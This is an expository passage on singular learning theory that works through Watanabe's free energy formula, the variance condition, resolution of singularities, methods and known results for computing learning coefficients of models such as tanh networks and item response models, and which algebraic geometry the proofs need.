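f(x,g(u)) = c_0(x) + c_1(x)u_1 + c_2(x)u_1² + …

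The coefficients also depend on the other coordinates, which we hold fixed at nonzero values. Let c_j be the first coefficient that is not zero for almost every x. As u_1 → 0, the left side of the inequality shrinks like u_1^(2j) and the right side like u_1^(2k_1). The inequality can therefore hold only if j ≥ k_1, which means that u_1^(k_1) divides f. Repeating the argument for the other coordinates gives

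f(x,g(u)) = u^k a(x,u),

where a(x,u) is analytic in u. (The letter a is Watanabe's and has nothing to do with the regression coefficient.)

The inequality concerns an average over x, but the conclusion holds for almost every x because f² is never negative, so its values cannot cancel in the average. The argument also relies on K being a product of powers of the coordinates, which lets us divide by one coordinate at a time. In the original coordinates of the two-parameter regression, E[f²] ≤ cK also holds, but √(a² + b²) is not analytic and does not divide f. Watanabe remarks in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* (2010) that both the variance condition and the resolution theorem are necessary here. His 2022 survey covers the division in one sentence that appeals to the factor theorem, and his 2007 paper gives a longer proof for models that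 contain the true distribution.

Taking the mean of f = u^k a(x,u) and dividing by u^k gives E[a(X,u)] = u^k, so a(X,u) has mean zero at every optimal parameter. If the model contains the truth, E[a(X,u)²] = 2 at those parameters, which is the variance found above.

### What "function-valued analytic" means

The expansion of f used power series whose coefficients are functions of x. Watanabe calls such an f function-valued analytic. The coefficients must lie in L^s(q), the space of functions c(x) with E|c(X)|^s finite, and the series must converge in the norm of that space. For the division, s = 2 is enough. In his 2007 paper, Watanabe takes s ≥ 6 because he also proves that expected errors converge.

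Many regression models meet this condition immediately. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* checks it for data with normal noise around a mean that is polynomial in w. In that case f is also a polynomial in w, and its coefficients depend simply on the noise and have finite moments of every order.

It is not enough for f to be analytic in w for each x separately. In the earlier mixture of N(0,1) and N(1,1), f equals −log(1 + wT), with T an unbounded function of x. For each x the series in w converges when |w| < 1/|T|, so no single radius works for every x. Dividing f by w still works, because f/w tends to −T as w → 0 and T has finite variance. Watanabe noted in 2007 that his theorems need only the factorisation f = u^k a(x,u), with a suitably well-behaved a.

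An analytic K is not enough either. Let the regression function be w(x₁ cos(1/w) + x₂ sin(1/w)), with value 0 at w = 0, and let the truth be w = 0. Then K = ½w², which is analytic and needs no resolution. If x₁ and x₂ have finite fourth moments, the variance condition holds too. But f/w is close to −y(x₁ cos(1/w) + x₂ sin(1/w)), which oscillates faster and faster as w → 0 and has no limit.

### What fails without the variance condition

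Suppose that f = w s(x) + w⁴, where s has mean zero and variance 1. Then K = w⁴ is in normal crossing form, with k = 2, but E[f²] = w² + w⁸ is far larger than K near w = 0. Dividing f by u^k = w² gives s(x)/w + w², which diverges as w → 0 wherever s(x) ≠ 0. Further resolution cannot help, because K is already as simple as it can be.

Write S for (1/√n) Σ s(X_i), which is approximately standard normal for large n. Then

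nK_n(w) = nw⁴ + √n wS.

The two terms are of similar size when |w| is about n^(−1/6). Their sum has a minimum of about −0.47|S|^(4/3)n^(1/3), so the free energy contains a random term of order n^(1/3). With |S| = 1 and n = 10⁶, this term is about −47, while the usual penalty λ log n, with λ = ¼, is only 3.5. Near this minimum, the expected excess loss K is of order n^(−2/3) instead of the usual 1/n.

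Watanabe's 2010 paper shows the same rate in an actual model. The true distribution is a two-dimensional standard normal centred at the origin, and the model is a normal distribution centred at (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)). The squared distance between the centres is a⁴ + 1, so the best parameter is a = 0, and K = a⁴/2. Near a = 0, the model's centre moves almost exactly along a circle around the true centre. The density changes to first order in a, so E[f²] is of order a², but the expected loss changes only to fourth order.

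The condition holds if the model is regular. Near the optimal parameter w_0, K is then at least a positive constant times |w − w_0|², and E[f²] is at most a constant times |w − w_0|², because f is zero at w_0.

It also holds, under mild integrability assumptions, if the model contains the truth. In that case exp(−f) = p(x|w)/q(x), which has mean 1, so

K = E[f] = E[f + exp(−f) − 1].

For small t, t + exp(−t) − 1 is close to t²/2, so K is close to ½E[f²] near the optimal parameters. This is also why a(X,u) has variance 2 there. The integrability assumptions deal with observations for which f is large.

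Many singular models that do not contain the true distribution also satisfy the condition. Suppose the true noise in the crossed-lines regression has variance 4, but the model assumes 1. The optimal parameters are still the two axes, K is still a²b², and E[f²] is still at most a constant times K. The variance of a(X,u) at the optimal parameters is now 8.

Levine, in an introduction for mathematicians, calls the condition "a mild variance bound", which is fair when the model contains the true distribution. Jin studies economic agents whose models may be wrong, and so has to list the condition as a separate assumption. The condition also implies that all optimal parameters give the same density, since it forces E[f²] = 0 wherever K = 0.

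### The standard form and its limit

Substituting f = u^k a(x,u) into the sample average gives what Watanabe calls the standard form:

K_n(g(u)) = u^(2k) − u^k ξ_n(u)/√n, where ξ_n(u) = (1/√n) Σ [u^k − a(X_i,u)].

No division by zero remains, and ξ_n is a continuous random function on the whole manifold, including the points that lie over optimal parameters. (Watanabe's 2010 paper and Takamura and Aoyagi (2014), in *Singularities in learning theory and desingularization*, define ξ_n with the opposite sign, which does not match the minus sign in their standard forms. The limit has the same distribution either way.)

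At any single point u the ordinary central limit theorem applies, but the free energy depends on all points at once, so the proof uses a stronger theorem, which readers can accept without proving it. By this theorem, ξ_n converges in distribution, as a random function, to a Gaussian process ξ, which is a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. The process ξ has mean zero, and its covariance at points u and u′ is E[a(X,u)a(X,u′)] − u^k u′^k.

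The convergence requires tightness, which means that for any probability below 1, a single compact set of continuous functions contains each ξ_n with at least that probability. This rules out ever sharper spikes as n grows. Takamura and Aoyagi quote the theorem from the grey book for function-valued analytic f on a compact set. Here the set is compact because g is proper. The variance condition alone would bound the variance of ξ_n at each point, but infinitely many random variables with bounded variance can still have an unbounded maximum.

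The mixture in the online walk-through shows why a random vector is not enough. Its second component has weight c and mean μ, and the true distribution is standard normal. Near the line c = 0, f is approximately −c(exp(μx − μ²/2) − 1). Dividing this by cμ gives −(exp(μx − μ²/2) − 1)/μ, which is a different function of x for each μ, and no finite list of functions generates them all. Up to a positive factor, the limit of ξ_n along that line is a Gaussian process in μ with covariance (exp(μμ′) − 1)/(μμ′).

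### Assembling the free energy formula

The free energy is nL_n(w_0) minus the logarithm of ∫ exp(−nK_n(w)) φ(w) dw. Watanabe's 2007 paper uses a pair of inequalities that shorten the rest of the argument. The product √(nK) ξ_n is at most ½nK + ½ξ_n² in absolute value, so

½nK − ½ξ_n² ≤ nK_n ≤ (3/2)nK + ½ξ_n².

Let R_n be the largest value of |ξ_n(u)| on the manifold. Then the integral of exp(−nK_n) lies between

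exp(−½R_n²) ∫ exp(−(3/2)nK) φ dw and exp(½R_n²) ∫ exp(−½nK) φ dw.

By the volume formula, both integrals behave like constants times n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, with an error of at most ½R_n² plus a constant. Since ξ_n converges, R_n is bounded in probability. The error is therefore O_p(1), which proves the formula.

| Step | Kind |
|---|---|
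| Hironaka's theorem supplies finitely many charts with K = u^(2k) and a matching form for prior and Jacobian | geometry, quoted |
| The volume formula gives the size of ∫ exp(−nK) φ dw | analysis |
| The variance condition bounds E[f²] by a multiple of u^(2k) | probability |
| Comparing power series shows that u^k divides f | analysis |
| ξ_n converges to a Gaussian process, so R_n is bounded in probability | probability, quoted |
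| The inequalities for nK_n replace the sample average by K | analysis |

Watanabe's survey goes further and finds the limiting distribution of the remainder. Substituting t = nu^(2k) in the standard form turns the integral into

n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1) ∫∫ t^(λ−1) exp(−t + √t ξ_n(u)) dt du*,

up to smaller terms. Here du* is the limiting weight from the finer volume formula, summed over the charts.

We can work this out completely for the crossed-lines regression with a uniform prior on the square from −1 to 1. Let S = (1/√n) Σ x_i y_i, which is approximately normal with variance 2. Near the crossing, ξ_n equals S where ab is positive and −S where ab is negative, once the coordinates in each quadrant run from 0 to 1. Adding the four quadrants gives

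∫ exp(−nK_n) φ dw ≈ (√π/4) · n^(−1/2) log n · exp(S²/4),

and therefore

F_n ≈ nL_n(w_0) + ½ log n − log log n + log(4/√π) − S²/4.

The O_p(1) term is about 0.81 minus half the square of a standard normal variable. The random part, S²/4, is also approximately the gain in the sample's log likelihood from replacing w_0 with the best-fitting parameter.

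## The further algebra needed to compute a learning coefficient

Watanabe's proofs use only the existence of a resolution map. To find λ for a particular model, one has to construct the map or compute λ without it, and this takes algebra that the proofs don't use. Blowing up K directly is seldom practical, because K is an average over the data and often has no closed formula. The usual method, which Hirose describes, is to replace K with a simpler polynomial that has the same λ and resolve that instead. All the examples below assume a positive prior.

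### From K to polynomials

K and Q are comparable if there are positive constants c_1 and c_2 such that c_1 Q ≤ K ≤ c_2 Q near the optimal parameters. If they are, the set where K < ε contains the set where Q < ε/c_2 and lies inside the set where Q < ε/c_1. A constant factor in ε doesn't affect the exponents in the volume formula, so K and Q have the same λ and m.

Lin uses this to remove the logarithm from models with finitely many outcomes. Let outcome i have probability p_i(w) in the model and q_i > 0 in truth, and suppose the model contains the truth. With t_i = p_i(w)/q_i,

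K(w) = Σ q_i (t_i − 1 − log t_i).

Near t = 1, the function t − 1 − log t lies between two positive multiples of (t − 1)². K is therefore comparable to Σ (p_i(w) − q_i)², which is a polynomial whenever the p_i are polynomials.

In regression, K is half a mean squared difference between two functions of the input x, and we can expand those functions in powers of x. Take a network with one hidden unit and prediction a tanh(bx), let the true function be zero, and let the inputs be bounded. For small b,

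a tanh(bx) = ab x − (1/3)ab³ x³ + (2/15)ab⁵ x⁵ − …

Every coefficient is a multiple of ab. Taking out this factor gives

K = a²b² · ½E[(tanh(bx)/b)²].

The second factor is positive and equals ½E[x²] at b = 0, so K is comparable to a²b². This gives λ = ½ and m = 2, the same values as for the crossed lines.

### Ideals and the Hilbert basis theorem

With two hidden units the prediction is a_1 tanh(b_1x) + a_2 tanh(b_2x). Up to constants, its coefficients are

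s_k = a_1b_1^k + a_2b_2^k, for k = 1, 3, 5, …

No single product divides them all, so we seem to have infinitely many polynomials to deal with. However, b_1² and b_2² are the two roots of t² − (b_1² + b_2²)t + b_1²b_2² = 0, and it follows that

s_(k+4) = (b_1² + b_2²) s_(k+2) − b_1²b_2² s_k.

Starting from s_1 and s_3, this recurrence produces every later coefficient. For example, s_5 = (b_1² + b_2²)s_3 − b_1²b_2²s_1.

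The ideal generated by some functions f_1, …, f_r is the set of all combinations h_1f_1 + … + h_rf_r, where the h_i are functions too. In this language, s_1 and s_3 generate the ideal of the whole list. This matters because of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If g = h_1f_1 + … + h_rf_r, then

g² ≤ (h_1² + … + h_r²)(f_1² + … + f_r²),

and the first bracket is bounded on a closed and bounded region. Two finite lists that generate the same ideal therefore have comparable sums of squares, and the same λ and m. For the two-unit network, K is comparable to s_1² + s_3² near b_1 = b_2 = 0, as long as |x| takes at least two nonzero values. (Otherwise x³ is a multiple of x on the data, and the two terms can cancel.)

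We can't always count on such a recurrence, but the Hilbert basis theorem guarantees a similar outcome in general, because every ideal of polynomials in finitely many variables has a finite list of generators. Even if a model has infinitely many polynomial coefficients, finitely many of them generate the rest, and the sum of their squares can replace K. The theorem does not give the number needed. For tanh networks with one input and H hidden units, Aoyagi (2008), in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*, shows that the first H coefficients are enough.

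### Rules for λ

Lin proves the following rules in a slightly different notation. K_1 and K_2 are non-negative analytic functions with values (λ_1, m_1) and (λ_2, m_2).

| Situation | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| K_1 ≤ cK_2 for some constant c | λ_1 ≤ λ_2 |
| K_1 and K_2 are sums of squares of generators of the same ideal | same λ and m |
| An analytic change of coordinates with an analytic inverse turns K_1 into K_2 | same λ and m |
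| K = K_1 + K_2, with no parameters in common | λ = λ_1 + λ_2 and m = m_1 + m_2 − 1 |
| K = K_1K_2, with no parameters in common | λ is the smaller of λ_1 and λ_2, with its own m; if they are equal, m = m_1 + m_2 |

When K is a sum, the integral of exp(−nK) factors into two integrals, so the free energy penalties add. When K is a product, the zeta function factors, so the orders of the poles add if λ_1 = λ_2.

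The rules can save a lot of work. Consider

K = (xy + z)² + x²y⁴.

A direct resolution by repeated blow-ups ends in four charts, whose smallest ratios are 1, 1, 3/4 and 3/4. The coordinate change z′ = z + xy has Jacobian 1 and turns K into z′² + x²y⁴. The first term, z′², has λ = 1/2. For x²y⁴, the product rule gives λ = min(1/2, 1/4) = 1/4. So K has λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and m = 1.

The sum rule applies only when the terms share no parameters. If the two hidden units contributed separately to K, then K would be a_1²b_1² + a_2²b_2², and the rule would give λ = 1 and m = 3. In the actual network, the units' contributions can cancel, which makes K small on a larger set. The comparison rule shows only that λ is at most 1.

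Another useful bound follows from the derivatives alone. Suppose K is comparable to a sum of squares f_1² + … + f_s², and the matrix of first derivatives of the f_i has rank r at an optimal parameter inside W. In suitable coordinates, r parameters appear to first order and the other d − r only to second order or higher. K is then at most a constant times the sum of r squares and d − r fourth powers, so

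λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4 = (d + r)/4.

All these calculations are local, and the λ in the free energy formula is the smallest local value over all optimal parameters. This minimum need not occur where K vanishes to the highest order. For example, K = (x² + y² + z²)²(x − 1)² vanishes to order 4 at the origin, where the local value is 3/4, but only to order 2 on the plane x = 1, where the local value is 1/2. This contradicts Lin's inference, drawn from a conjectured relation between order and threshold, that the minimum must lie at a point of highest order.

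### Newton polyhedra

The sketch for two parameters in the section on blow-ups extends to any number of them. It comes from a simple estimate. Give each parameter w_i a whole-number weight v_i ≥ 0, not all zero. The weighted degree of a term w^α is v_1α_1 + … + v_dα_d, and we write N for the smallest weighted degree in K. On the box where |w_i| ≤ s^(v_i), K is at most a constant times s^N, and the volume of the box is a constant times s^(v_1 + … + v_d). If N > 0, then

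λ ≤ (v_1 + … + v_d)/N.

For y² + x⁴, the weights 1 for x and 2 for y give 3/4, which is the correct value.

The best weights come from the Newton polyhedron, which is the convex hull of the earlier sketch, drawn in d dimensions. If the diagonal (t, …, t) enters it at t = δ, the best bound of this kind is λ ≤ 1/δ. If the bound is exact because the condition below holds, m is the codimension of the smallest face that contains the entry point. (The codimension of a face is d minus its dimension.)

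Lin gives a condition under which the bound is exact for K = f_1² + … + f_r². For each bounded face of the polyhedron of all terms in the f_i, we keep only the terms of each f_i that lie on that face. The condition is that, for every such face, these shortened functions have no common real zero with every coordinate nonzero. Single-term functions always satisfy it, since a monomial is nonzero wherever all its variables are nonzero. When the condition holds, monomial substitutions are enough to resolve K.

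The function (x + y)² + y⁴ becomes y² + x⁴ in slanted coordinates, which gives the correct value, λ = 3/4. Two other calculations give wrong values. The polygon in the original coordinates gives 1, because the shortened function x + y vanishes on a line. Dropping y⁴, which lies above the polygon's only bounded edge, gives 1/2. A change of coordinates also helps with (xy + z)² + x²y⁴. The original polyhedron gives only λ ≤ 1, but the polyhedron in x, y and z′ = xy + z gives λ = 3/4.

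According to Aoyagi, most functions that arise from layered models fail the condition, so one has to change coordinates first. In the two-unit network, subtracting b_1²s_1 from s_3 gives the generators

a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 and a_2b_2(b_2² − b_1²).

Blow up b_1 = b_2 = 0 with b_1 = b and b_2 = bt, and replace a_1 with c = a_1 + a_2t. The generators become bc and a_2b³t(t² − 1), with Jacobian |b|. Near t = 0 the factor t² − 1 is a unit, so K is comparable to

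b²c² + a_2²b⁶t².

Both generators are now monomials, up to a unit. In the box estimate, the Jacobian counts the weight of b twice. Weights 1 for b, 2 for c and 0 for the others give λ ≤ (2 + 2)/6 = 2/3. For the opposite bound, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

b²c² + a_2²b⁶t² ≥ (b²c²)^(3/4) (a_2²b⁶t²)^(1/4) = |b|³ |c|^(3/2) |a_2t|^(1/2).

The ratios for the right-hand side are 2/3 for b, 2/3 for c, and 2 for a_2 and t, so λ ≥ 2/3. The points t = 1 and t = −1 behave like t = 0, and swapping the two units gives the same result in the other chart. So λ = 2/3, the value in Watanabe's 1999 paper.

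### What is known about particular models

Aoyagi's theorem covers any number of hidden units. For H tanh units with one input, one output and a true function of zero, let k be the whole part of √H. Then

λ = (H + k² + k)/(4k + 2).

This gives λ = ½ for one unit, 2/3 for two, and 5 for 100, compared with d/2 = 100 for the 200 parameters of the 100-unit network. If the true network also has hidden units, the model's units form groups around them, and the λ's of the groups add. The same family of ideals describes normal mixtures with known variance.

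*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* presents such values as a shopping problem. For H tanh units and a true function equal to zero, the budget is H, and there is one item at each of the prices 1, 3, 5, …, which are the powers in the series for tanh. We buy the cheapest items first and may buy a fraction of the last one. The number of items bought is 2λ. A budget of 2 buys one item and a third of the next, so 2λ = 4/3. A budget of 100 buys ten whole items. The series for swish, another activation function, has the powers 1, 2, 4, 6, …. With two swish units, the budget buys one item and half of the next, which gives λ ≤ 3/4.

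With more inputs and outputs, each step of the rule involves several coefficients, and the number of output weights limits how many of them we can use. The rule then gives only an upper bound on λ. One example is a linear network with prediction ABx, where A and B are 2 × 2 matrices and the truth is zero. The rule gives λ ≤ 2, while Aoyagi's formula for linear networks gives λ = 3/2. The bound can be too large because the derivation of the rule leaves out some charts, which can give a smaller ratio. In this example, it leaves out the charts where B is singular but not zero.

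*Item response models* describe test results. *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani, 2026) treats the version in which the log odds that respondent i answers item j correctly are a_j(θ_i − b_j), where θ_i is ability, b_j is difficulty and a_j measures how well the item separates respondents. Setting θ_1 = 0 leaves 2M + N − 1 parameters for M items and N respondents. Multiplying every a_j by a constant and dividing every b_j and θ_i by it leaves the success probabilities unchanged. If every item's success probability varies between respondents, this rescaling is the only redundancy, and λ = (2M + N − 2)/2.

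More happens when the true probabilities are all ½. With one item, K is comparable to

a²[b² + (θ_2 − b)² + … + (θ_N − b)²],

and the product rule gives λ = ½ for any N ≥ 2. The paper has explicit formulas for every truth that the model contains. They apply when the same N respondents supply more and more complete tables of answers. In practice the number of respondents usually grows instead, and the formulas don't directly cover that case.

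The set of functions that a network with polynomial activations can represent may itself have singular points. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* proves that λ need not drop at such a point. Let d be the number of parameters left after removing the network's symmetries. If the derivative of the map from parameters to functions has rank d at every parameter that gives the true function, then λ = d/2. This holds even if the set of functions crosses itself at the true function, because each parameter corresponds to a single smooth branch. At a parameter where the rank drops to r, the earlier bound gives λ ≤ (d + r)/4.

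The network b(ax)^r, with r ≥ 2, represents multiples of x^r. These form a line with no singular point, but the learning coefficient λ can still differ from the usual ½. If the true function is zero, K is a constant times a^(2r)b², so λ = 1/(2r).

For two parameters, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues compute λ exactly whenever K is comparable to a polynomial, using a program in the algebra system SageMath. Earlier methods could run forever because the required change of coordinates may be an infinite power series. They use the program to show that λ can fall as layers are added to polynomial networks that repeat the same weights in every layer. Their survey of exact results also includes Drton and colleagues' 2025 solution for factor analysis and Aoyagi's 2024 solution for linear networks of any depth.

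*Classification of Real Hyperplane Singularities by Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Kosta and Windisch, 2024) solves the case where f is a product of linear factors, and also provides a SageMath program. Each intersection of the hyperplanes where factors vanish gives a ratio, its codimension divided by the number of factors that vanish on it, counted with their powers. The threshold of f is the smallest of these ratios. For f = xy(x + y), each of the three lines gives 1 and the origin, where they meet, gives 2/3, so the threshold is 2/3. Squaring f doubles the number of factors, so K = x²y²(x + y)² has λ = 1/3.

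When no exact formula exists, we may still be able to find an upper bound. λ is the minimum of the values at the optimal parameters, so the value at any optimal parameter is an upper bound. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* gives a formula for this value at many points where the optimal set is smooth. One of its examples is the binomial mixture from the section on blow-ups, with the mixing weight as a third parameter. In suitable coordinates K is still comparable to y² + x⁴, so λ ≤ 3/4.

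Lin's largest example shows how much a correct λ can matter at a modest sample size. A 3 × 3 table classifies 132 schizophrenic patients by how often relatives visited and how long recovery took. The model is a mixture with two hidden groups and nine parameters. Two of these are redundant at the best-fitting distribution, and λ is 7/2 instead of 9/2. The exact log marginal likelihood is −273.2, compared with −280.8 using the BIC penalty and −275.9 using the correct λ. The formula's bounded term can account for the remaining error.

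### Limits of the software

General computer algebra soon becomes slow. Fadinger-Held and Windisch (2026), in *Estimation of Calculation Errors and Resolution of Singularities*, study the common mistake of averaging the fuel economy of n trips instead of dividing total distance by total fuel. The difference between the two answers leads to a polynomial in 2n variables. Using the algebra system Macaulay2 on a PC with 16 GB of memory, they found the threshold for n = 3 and n = 4, but not for n = 5.

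Lin also provides a small Macaulay2 library that works from the Newton polyhedron. Its answers are exact for ideals generated by monomials and upper bounds for other ideals, so it is best to simplify the generators by hand first, as in the two-unit network.

### Complex thresholds and factors of two

Algebraic geometers have tabulated many more complex thresholds than real ones. Aoyagi warns that the complex threshold of a single function never exceeds 1, while the real one can. For x² + y² + z², as shown earlier, the complex threshold is 1 and the real threshold is 3/2. If the real zero set has codimension 1, as a curve in the plane does, the real threshold can't exceed 1 either.

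The real and complex thresholds can agree while their multiplicities differ. Fadinger-Held and Windisch discuss x² + y², whose complex zeros are two crossing lines, so its complex threshold is 1 with multiplicity 2. Over the reals, the threshold is 1 with multiplicity 1, so using the complex values would add a false log log n term to the free energy of a regular model. For products of real linear factors, the real and complex values agree, because every centre in their resolution is a real linear space.

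The other easy mistake is to miss the factor of two seen earlier in Lin's convention, which arises whenever the input is a function f or an ideal instead of K. The table shows what each convention gives for the crossed lines, K = x²y².

| Source | Input | Threshold | To get λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe | K = x²y² | ½ | use as it is |
| Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues | K = x²y² | ½ | use as it is |
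| Lin | the ideal generated by xy | 1 | halve |
| Kosta and Windisch | f = xy | 1 | halve |
| Fadinger-Held and Windisch | f = xy | 1 | halve |

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues write the ratio as (h + 1)/k, where k is the whole exponent of K. This equals Watanabe's (h + 1)/(2k), where the exponent is 2k. The multiplicity is 2 in every row and needs no correction. The test on a regular model works here too. If an unfamiliar paper or program gives d instead of d/2 for that model, halving its other values corrects them.

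## What a graduate course teaches that the proofs do not use

Watanabe's proofs use little of what a first-year graduate course in algebraic geometry teaches. Hartshorne's classic textbook, *Algebraic Geometry*, goes from varieties (solution sets of polynomial equations) through schemes and cohomology to curves and surfaces. Vakil's newer textbook, *The Rising Sea*, begins with categories and sheaves and reaches blow-ups in chapter 22. Neither table of contents lists resolution of singularities, the one deep theorem from the subject that Watanabe needs.

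A real course looks much the same. *MA595AGI* (Murayama, 2025), the notes for a first semester at Purdue University, follows Hartshorne and reaches the definition of a scheme in its last two pages. A reader of Watanabe could use the parts on projective space, the Hilbert basis theorem, blow-ups and the derivative test for singular points. Together these fill fewer than 20 of the 142 pages, and even they assume an algebraically closed field, one in which every non-constant polynomial has a root, which the real numbers are not. The second-semester notes, *MA665* (Murayama, 2025), open with categories, sheaves and sheaf cohomology.

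### The syllabus, item by item

| Topic | What it is | In Watanabe's proofs? | Where a reader may still meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nullstellensatz | A theorem that matches solution sets with ideals over an algebraically closed field | No; it is false over the reals | Complex thresholds |
| Zariski topology | A topology whose closed sets are the solution sets of polynomial equations | No; "near" means near in ordinary distance | The words "open" and "dense" in algebra papers |
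| Schemes | Spaces that record the equations and their multiplicities as well as the points | No; K already carries this information | Papers on thresholds |
| Sheaves | A rule that gives the functions on each open set, so that matching local functions glue together | No; charts are enough | Proofs of Hironaka's theorem |
| Sheaf cohomology | A measure of what prevents local pieces from gluing | No; partitions of unity do the gluing | The general theory of b-functions |
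| Divisors | Sums of hypersurfaces with whole-number coefficients | Only in disguise, as the exponents k and h | Almost any geometric paper on λ |
| Line bundles | Families of lines, one over each point of a space | No | The geometers' treatment of the Jacobian |
| Riemann–Roch | A formula that helps count the functions on a curve with limited poles | No | Error-correcting codes built from curves |
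| Intersection theory | A count of how often curves or larger sets meet | No | Checks on exponents |
| Moduli | Spaces whose points stand for geometric objects | Only the simplest case, the space of lines through a point | Models with low-rank matrices |
| Positive characteristic | Number systems in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0 | No | Algebraic methods for complex thresholds |

The Nullstellensatz implies that if a complex polynomial g vanishes wherever F does, then F divides some power of g. This can fail over the reals, where x vanishes wherever x² + y² = 0 but x² + y² divides no power of x. Watanabe's proofs avoid this problem because they only divide by a coordinate, which also works over the reals.

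The Zariski topology is too coarse for a Bayesian integral. Murayama shows that its closed sets on a line are the finite sets and the whole line. Every open set around an optimal parameter therefore contains all but finitely many points of the line, and the set where K(w) < ε is usually not open.

Polynomial coordinates are too restrictive as well. Murayama's first example is the cissoid of Diocles, a curve that the ancient Greeks used to double the cube, with the equation

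y²(2r − x) = x³, where r > 0.

Near the origin, y′ = y√(2r − x) can replace y as a coordinate, which turns the curve y²(2r − x) = x³ into the cusp y′² = x³. So K = (y²(2r − x) − x³)² has λ = 5/12 at the origin, like the cusp, and needs no new blow-ups. The square root is analytic near x = 0, but it is not a polynomial or a ratio of polynomials, so algebraic geometers have to use power series to make the same change of coordinates.

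The proofs do not use sheaf cohomology because Watanabe glues the charts with a partition of unity, whose members are smooth but cannot be analytic. Cohomology measures how gluing can fail when the functions must be polynomial or analytic.

Intersection theory is not needed either, but it gives a useful check on calculations with two parameters. The exponent of an exceptional curve, multiplied by one plus the number of later blow-ups at points of that curve, must equal the sum of the exponents of the curves that meet it, including at complex crossing points. For y² − x³, the exceptional curves have exponents 2, 3 and 6. The first two each meet only the third, and 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6. The third meets both of them and the cusp curve, and 6 × 1 = 2 + 3 + 1.

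Hartshorne's appendix on the Weil conjectures begins with "the zeta function", which a reader of Watanabe may mistake for the integral of K(w)^z. Hartshorne's function counts the solutions of equations over finite fields.

### The case for learning schemes and sheaves

Windisch (2026), who works on real log canonical thresholds, takes a different view of what to teach. His course on singular learning theory at KU Leuven had thirteen one-hour sessions. The third introduced locally ringed spaces, schemes, analytic spaces and coherent sheaves of ideals. Resolution of singularities came next, and the free energy formula and its proof took three sessions after that. The audience partly explains this choice, since one question for the opening session was why an algebraic geometer should care.

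A locally ringed space is a space with a sheaf of functions in which any function that is nonzero at a point has an inverse near that point. (For schemes, "function" has a slightly wider meaning.) Analytic manifolds and schemes are both examples, so the same vocabulary covers analytic and polynomial models. A coherent sheaf of ideals gives a finitely generated ideal on each small enough open set, and these ideals agree where the sets overlap.

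Geometers use a sheaf of ideals because it can describe a curve globally even when no single function can. The exceptional curve in the blow-up of the plane is an example. It is u = 0 in one chart and s = 0 in the other. On the overlap s = uv, and v has no zeros there, so u and s generate the same ideal, and the ideals from the two charts form one sheaf. A single analytic function replacing both u and s would need a simple zero along the curve and no other zeros. It would then change sign across the curve. But the rest of the blow-up is the plane without the origin, which is connected, so the function would have to keep one sign there.

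Ideals also suit the calculation of λ. Windisch's question for the session on resolution is how to transform an ideal into a monomial ideal, meaning one generated by products of powers of the coordinates. Suppose K = f_1² + … + f_r², and suppose that a map g turns the ideal of the f_i into the ideal generated by the single product u^k. Then each f_i(g(u)) equals u^k q_i(u) for some analytic q_i. Since u^k is in turn a combination of the f_i(g(u)), the q_i cannot all vanish at the same point. So

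K(g(u)) = u^(2k)(q_1² + … + q_r²),

and the bracket is a unit. This gives the normal crossing form with its even exponents, and there was no need to expand K.

Proofs of Hironaka's theorem need the language most. Włodarczyk starts from a coherent sheaf of ideals on a smooth variety, as does Matsuki in *Notes on the Inductive Algorithm of Resolution of Singularities*. Even a reader who cares about only one function has to work with ideals, because the induction on dimension uses the ideal generated by the function and its partial derivatives. The induction also depends on choices that differ from one open set to the next. Matsuki explains how numbers computed separately on each set agree on the overlaps and so determine one global sequence of blow-ups.

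Matsuki and Włodarczyk first assume an algebraically closed field and remove the assumption later. Matsuki does so by showing that the procedure respects every symmetry. For real equations, the relevant symmetry is complex conjugation, and because the procedure treats a point and its conjugate alike, real equations can define all the centres. The assumption of characteristic zero is harder to remove. Włodarczyk needs it only once, to find the smooth hypersurface on which the induction continues. The hypersurface comes from derivatives, and in characteristic p the derivative of x^p is px^(p−1) = 0.

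Watanabe's theorems need only local resolutions, not a global one. The version of the resolution theorem he quotes from Atiyah in the grey book resolves K only near one point. Since W is compact, finitely many such neighbourhoods cover it, and a partition of unity on W splits the integral among them. We can then resolve K separately on each neighbourhood, using unrelated maps. Each piece has its own λ and m, and the whole integral has the smallest λ, with the largest m among the pieces that attain it. The argument still works with the random function ξ_n, because the maximum of finitely many bounded quantities is bounded.

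So a reader who wants only these theorems would spend a long time learning the language of schemes. The Purdue course takes a semester to reach the definition of a scheme. Even then, Włodarczyk's paper does not quite cover the analytic K of a neural network, because it treats algebraic varieties and leaves analytic spaces to a separate paper. Windisch also had to deal with this gap, and spent a late session on two techniques for reducing analytic problems to algebraic ones.

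Someone who only wants to follow research on λ needs less of the course, since much of that research requires the vocabulary but not the theory behind it. Such research is likely to grow. One of the three aims of MPI CBG's *Singular Learning Theory Days* (2026) was to introduce complex and algebraic geometers to learning coefficients. The meeting was planned for October in Dresden, with Windisch among the organisers.

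### A dictionary for birational geometry

Birational geometry studies spaces that agree outside a smaller set, as a blow-up and the original space do. Geometers describe a resolution by its hypersurfaces instead of its charts. The zeros of K(g(u)) form hypersurfaces E_1, E_2, … in M, called prime divisors. Blow-ups create some of these, called exceptional, and the others come from hypersurfaces on which K was already zero. The divisor of K(g(u)) is the sum of the E_j with coefficients 2k_j, and the relative canonical divisor is the corresponding sum for the Jacobian determinant.

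The last column of the table refers to K = (y² − x³)² and the exceptional curve of the third blow-up.

| Watanabe | Birational geometry | Cusp |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution map g | Log resolution | three blow-ups |
| The set u_j = 0 | Prime divisor E_j | third exceptional curve |
| 2k_j | Multiplicity of K along E_j | 12 |
| h_j, for a positive prior | Coefficient of E_j in the relative canonical divisor | 4 |
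| h_j + 1 | Log discrepancy of E_j | 5 |
| λ | Real log canonical threshold of K | 5/12 |
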